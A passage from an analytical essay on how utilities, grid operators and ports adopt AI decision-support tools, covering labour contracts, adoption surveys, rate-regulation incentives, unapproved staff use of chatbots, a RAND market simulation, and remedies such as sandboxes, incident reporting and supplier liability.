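The testing provisions fit AI tools poorly. An employer can demonstrate new technology during the local talks for up to 30 days, or as long as is reasonably feasible. By the rule of three, a tool that runs for 30 days without a failure could still fail as often as one day in ten, and a demonstration in June doesn't show how the tool performs in winter storms. After the employer introduces the technology, the union can request an independent audit of whether it performs as promised. An employer that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union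 may withhold labour.

Under the contract clause that most restricts planning tools, employers "shall not use automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical functions. The contract lists drawing up loading plans and controlling where containers go in the yard as clerical work. Using software that places containers by itself would almost certainly break this rule. It is less clear whether a tool may suggest a position that a clerk then checks and enters. An employer could argue that the clerk still performs the function, and the union could answer that a clerk who accepts every suggestion no longer does. Major updates to a terminal's main software also need review with union clerks, so retraining a model might reopen the question.

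The contract covers dockworkers but not pilots or traffic operators. A port could start sending an arrival forecast to its pilots next week, while a terminal might need several months of talks before using the same forecast to rearrange clerks' work.

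## Does accountability set the right pace?

The dockworkers' contract at least limits how long a dispute over new technology can last. Power and water companies rarely have such a deadline, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is testing a tool carefully or has stopped working on it.

### How far adoption has gone

Surveys of AI at utilities give very different impressions because they count different things. In 2024 PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, still described its work with AI as exploration. Its paper, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set out five needs a company must meet to deploy and sustain AI.

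Enlit (2025) reports that in a survey the following summer, 96% of respondents called AI a strategic priority, but only 4% said their company had a mature, well-funded programme. The survey had 166 respondents, according to Utility Dive, and the uses they found promising were largely office work, such as regulatory reporting, compliance and training.

By April 2026 the figures looked much higher. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned American utilities and found that all the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI and 38% AI agents, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*. These figures count a two-month pilot the same as a tool in daily use. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. Such tools influence where a company sends its crews, but only some are used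 in the control room.

None of these surveys counts the tools that influence what an operator does at the desk. The closest substitutes are individual cases, such as NESO's 13 grid companies with partly developed topology tools and the 43 South Korean water plants. There seems to be no survey for ports.

Utilities are slow to move from a pilot to full use. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 84% of 134 American innovation leaders said it takes their company more than a year, compared with 78% in 2025 and 66% in 2024. The rise since 2024 is probably real if that year's sample was of similar size, but the rise since 2025 could easily be chance in samples this small. The question covered innovation projects of every kind, so the figures aren't specific to AI or to its use in control rooms. Respondents blamed a shortage of people skilled in AI and the industry's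 cautious culture. A lack of money for trials cannot be the whole explanation, since 72% of them had larger innovation budgets than the year before.

### Who pays for a failed pilot and who keeps the savings

A regulated utility cannot set its own prices. In the traditional American system, a state regulator periodically sets bills that should bring in

*R* = *O* + *D* + *rB*,

where *O* is the year's running costs, including taxes, *D* is depreciation, *B* is the value of equipment that customers have not yet paid off, and *r* is the permitted rate of return. A new transformer increases *B* and therefore profit. A software subscription usually belongs in *O*, which earns no return. If the software reduces other running costs, the company keeps the difference only until the next review, when the regulator lowers bills to match.

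Suppose a pilot costs €2 million and, if it succeeds, the tool saves €6 million a year for ten years. For customers and the company together, the pilot is worth funding if its chance of success is above 2/60, or one in 30. A company that pays for the pilot and keeps the savings for only two years needs a chance above 2/12, or one in six. Regulators often pass savings on fuel and congestion straight to customers. A company that keeps none of the savings loses money on the pilot even if it succeeds.

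In the same National Grid Partners survey, 87% of innovation leaders said that rules on bills limit the returns on innovation, though people who run innovation budgets have an interest in saying so. *Why AI Pilots Stall Without Operating Discipline*, a commentary in Power Magazine, describes how, as a result, a pilot that a company funds as discretionary innovation, outside the investment plan its regulator has approved, struggles to survive the next round of budget cuts.

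Britain funds many trials through an innovation allowance, which customers pay for largely through their bills. National Grid spent £19.3 million of it in 2025/26 and expected to spend £25 million the following year, according to its *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26*. Only part of that spending is on AI. An allowance like this removes most of the company's loss from a failed pilot, but it gives the company no reason to install a tool that works.

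A regulator can also overcorrect. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company allowed to earn a generous return on capital has a reason to invest too much. If AI software earned the same return as a transformer, a utility could profit from buying an expensive system that its operators never used.

### The case for going slowly

Most of the people who lost power in the 2003 blackout were not FirstEnergy's customers and had no influence over its software, training or tree trimming. As the earlier break-even calculation showed, a company that bears only a small part of such a loss can accept far more risk than is good for everyone else. Outsiders therefore have good reason to restrain it.

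In the trade publication RTO Insider, columnist Dej Knuckey argues that AI makes this more urgent. She warns that without a definition of "reliable AI", the industry risks "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism". ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid companies, has also asked the European Commission for AI safety standards tailored to critical infrastructure.

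Knuckey's contrast is too simple. FirstEnergy's alarm software was conventional, yet it failed silently for more than an hour. A forecast with a random error of known size can be safer than a fixed rule that nobody has tested since the network changed. A tool's safety depends on whether the company knows how often it fails and can contain the failure.

The argument also depends on companies being tempted to hurry. A utility that must pass all its savings on to customers has little reason to hurry. The temptation is stronger when a tool lets the company cut staff between reviews, or run lines closer to their limits when it is rewarded for doing so. Regulators therefore have the most reason to slow the adoption of these tools. Shared harm is a poor reason to spend two years approving a tool that searches procedures, provided operators still open the page it cites.

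### What delay costs

A blackout has a clear start and is investigated, so its harm is easier to see than the losses from not installing a tool, which are spread over thousands of ordinary hours. If better switching would let a congested line carry 50 more megawatts of wind power for 400 hours a year, a year's delay wastes 20,000 megawatt-hours. At €60 per megawatt-hour, that is €1.2 million, which customers pay as part of a much larger congestion bill. Accident statistics also leave out the maintenance that TenneT postpones because of congestion.

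Delay can do far more harm than this. In South Bend, each year without sensors and automatic valves meant more sewage in the river. Deloitte's report puts the cost of outages to American customers at $121 billion in 2024, nearly double the seven-year average, according to T&D World. AI could prevent only some of those outages, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

How much is lost by delaying AI depends heavily on the tool. RAND, the American research organisation, modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings cut average costs by around 10% and more than doubled energy reserves. AI control of wind turbines barely reduced costs, so adopting it a year later would have made almost no difference.

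Delay is worth its cost as long as the company learns enough from it. The tool in the break-even example saves €20,000 a day, so another year of testing costs €7.3 million. With a possible loss of €1 billion, the extra year is worth that cost only if it lowers the chance that the tool ever causes a blackout by more than 0.73 percentage points. A first year of daily plans with no bad ones lowers the upper bound on the share of bad plans to 0.8%, but a second lowers it only to 0.4%. At some point a company would learn more from a different test, or from letting a few operators use the tool with a tight limit on its authority.

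Utilities also adopt well-understood automation slowly, so fear of being blamed for AI is probably not the main cause of delay. One example is equipment that locates a fault on local lines, isolates it and restores power to everyone else. The US Department of Energy credits it with halving both the number of customers affected by an outage and the minutes they spend without power. Only 12% of the utilities in a 2026 survey had fully deployed it, and 52% named capital cost as the biggest barrier, according to T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'*. The survey was commissioned by a supplier of grid equipment, which had an interest in the finding. Still, the technology is old enough that uncertainty about AI can't explain the low adoption.

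An operator has a reason to adopt decision support faster when delay costs it money. South Bend's consent decree made overflows expensive for the city, which then used its sensor data to negotiate a cheaper building programme. Few grid companies face comparable costs for congestion they could have avoided.

### Signatures instead of results

A third view is that companies answer for the wrong things. They can satisfy a reviewer with a policy, a training record and an operator's approval without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

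Recent regulatory requests give this view some support. Press accounts of New York's order and Connecticut's petition do not mention error rates. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide "the inventory requested", which New York's commission plans to use to decide what further regulation is needed. An inventory is a reasonable start, but a utility could accurately list a tool it had never properly tested.

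At one hypothetical company, an operator approves every recommendation, usually within 15 seconds, and nobody has measured how many bad ones get through. A second hypothetical company lets its tool adjust one device within fixed limits, has tested those limits under the worst credible conditions, and reviews a random sample of actions every week. The first company would look safer on a form that records whether a person approves each action.

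Measuring errors can put a company at a disadvantage. If it finds that its tool misses 1% of serious problems, and one of those misses later causes damage, the test report becomes evidence that the company knew of the risk. A company that never tested its tool can say it had no warning. A regulator can remove that defense by treating the failure to measure as imprudent in itself.

Companies make a similar mistake internally. The commentary in Power Magazine criticises utilities for counting models built and pilots launched. It recommends judging AI by measures that utilities already answer for, including the average minutes without power per customer (SAIDI) and the average number of interruptions per customer (SAIFI). These measures work well for a tool that speeds up repairs but are nearly useless for one meant to prevent a regional blackout, because the figures may not change for decades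 whether or not the tool works.

The best defence of paperwork is that a regulator can't wait for results when events are rare, and so has to examine the process. Some documents are also necessary for testing. Wilden reports that outputs companies cannot audit are partly holding back wider use. A log that lets an engineer rerun a decision is much more useful than a policy stating that operators review everything.

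Of the three views, this one best explains why the same company can adopt some tools too slowly and others too quickly. It may delay a harmless search tool because the approval form has no category for it, then accept a risky switching tool because an operator signs for each action. Speeding up or slowing down every project would leave both mistakes in place.

### Staff who do not wait

When a company postpones a decision on AI, its staff may use AI tools anyway. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the organisations reported unapproved use of AI tools, and some estimated that 80–90% of people were doing it. The other organisation had blocked such tools soon after ChatGPT became popular.

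Staff used the tools mostly to draft, summarise, research and write code. Interviewees knew of no unapproved agents and no safety-critical use. But some staff had uploaded engineering drawings and spreadsheets to public chatbots, and staff at one organisation had used AI to generate training materials. A mistake in those materials could affect decisions at the control desk months later, and nobody would connect it to AI.

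Slow approval was one of several causes. One interviewee said that a company on a five-year planning cycle cannot take advantage of an emerging technology, and another said that a company on a four-year regulatory cycle misses whatever it failed to anticipate. Other causes had little to do with regulation. The tools are cheap or free, they are on everyone's phone, and suppliers switch on AI features in software that the company has already approved.

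Many of the organisations responded by providing an approved assistant. Several interviewees thought strict blocking would only move unapproved use to personal devices, where the company can't see it. Unapproved use continued after the approved tools arrived, though interviewees generally believed the risk had fallen. The study has no before-and-after counts to test this. Senior staff may also not know what happens on a night shift, so it is only moderately reassuring that they haven't seen safety-critical use.

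A company considering whether to delay an AI tool should compare it with what operators might use instead. If an operator photographs a list of alarms and asks a chatbot on a phone what they mean, the company has no record of the advice and has not tested the chatbot. An approved lookup tool that is wrong 5% of the time, but cites its pages and keeps a log, could be safer. This is a reason to approve low-authority tools quickly, but not tools that recommend switching. A chatbot without the grid model is a poor substitute for a switching tool, and few operators would use it that way.

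### When many companies adopt at once

The second effect that a single company would miss appears in the RAND simulations mentioned earlier, in which grid performance fell as AI spread. The simulations come from a working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025). Its "operators" are power generators and load aggregators (companies that manage the combined demand of many customers), not control-room staff.

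Each generator decides how much power to produce, and each aggregator how much demand to serve. The researchers score the whole system as

benefits of consumption − cost of generation − *λ* × |demand + losses − generation|,

where *λ* is large, so any mismatch between supply and demand is expensive. At each step, the program picks one player at random to revise its decision, unless a communications fault has cut that player off. Players usually choose the option that pays them best but occasionally choose a worse one. The probability of choosing an option with payoff *u* is proportional to exp(*Tu*), so a higher *T* means fewer bad choices.

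Tapia and colleagues separately tested four AI advantages by letting some players consider more options, act more often, lose contact less often, or choose the best option more reliably. They tested each advantage with one, three, six, ten and twelve AI players on each side of the market, and ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 steps each.

Only the first kind caused the decline. Players with AI could consider every possible output, while the others considered only outputs close to their current one. With one or three AI players on each side, the score climbed close to its maximum of nearly zero and ended at around −15,000. With more, it climbed faster, but a growing number of runs later fell towards about −4.5 million. In the basic version of the model, no run that reached that level recovered. The paper describes six AI players a side as stable in one sentence and unstable in another,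 so the tipping point is uncertain.

A player that can choose any output might create a mismatch of 60 megawatts with one bad choice. If the others can each move by only 5 megawatts, twelve of them have to move in the right direction to repair it, and another large mistake may come before they finish. A player limited to small steps makes small mistakes, which the next player can usually correct.

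There are several reasons not to apply this directly to a real grid. The model has no overloaded lines or cascades, and its scores cannot be converted into money or blackouts. Real grid companies also have a central control room that can order several generators to change output together, which the paper suggests might repair the damage. The researchers could not fully reproduce the 2020 model they started from. That model had shown the bad equilibrium but not the better level near zero, so the "decline" starts from a level the original did not show. AI players with more options also made random mistakes under the same rule as before, whereas a real tool that examines more options might choose among them better.

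The simulations are therefore weak evidence that AI will destabilise grids, but they show how a pilot could be misleading. The first companies to adopt would have recorded only improvement, and so would a regulator reviewing them one at a time. The simulations also give some support to restricting the actions a tool can take, as TenneT's fixed shortlist does. But when the researchers limited AI players to nearby options as well, the system settled at about −970,000, far better than the collapse but much worse than with a few unrestricted players.

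### Four remedies and their results so far

A **regulatory sandbox** lets a company try a new technology under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed or clarified. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but still has to compensate anyone it harms. RAND also recommends sandboxes for grid AI, but it means places to test tools before they reach the grid. The difference matters because relaxing a rule doesn't make a live network safe to experiment on. No sandbox seems to have published results for a control-room tool by early December 2026.

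Shared test facilities address the cost of failure more directly. If ten companies split the €2 million pilot described above, each pays €200,000, and the chance of success each needs falls from one in six to one in 60. That works only if the result applies to all ten networks. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), a survey of 110 experts, concluded that grid companies had to change their research set-up before they could develop AI faster and still test it rigorously. The American laboratories and the water project described earlier are attempts at this, but they have produced plans, software and test protocols rather than evidence that companies adopt better tools sooner.

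Incident reporting would produce evidence fastest if it included mistakes that operators caught. If 13 grid companies each received 40 recommendations a day, they would receive about 190,000 a year in total. If one in 2,000 were bad, there would be about 95 cases to study each year, while reports limited to blackouts might contain none for decades. American aviation has collected confidential reports of this kind since 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the regulator. New York's twice-yearly reports are now closer to a list of software, but they could serve a similar purpose if the commission also asked for the number of recommendations, the number of known errors and how people found them.

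Supplier liability is hard to set at a level that changes behaviour without driving small suppliers out. ENTSO-E has asked for clear liability rules for AI tools in control rooms. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability, which leaves most of the question to contracts and national law. Suppose a supplier had to pay 10% of the cost of a €1 billion blackout, and its tool had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one each year. The expected cost would be €100,000 a year, which would add a tenth to a €1 million licence. The supplier could reduce that cost by making the tool safer, but a firm with €20 million in revenue would need insurance to cover a €100 million payment, and an insurer would want failure rates that hardly anyone has measured.
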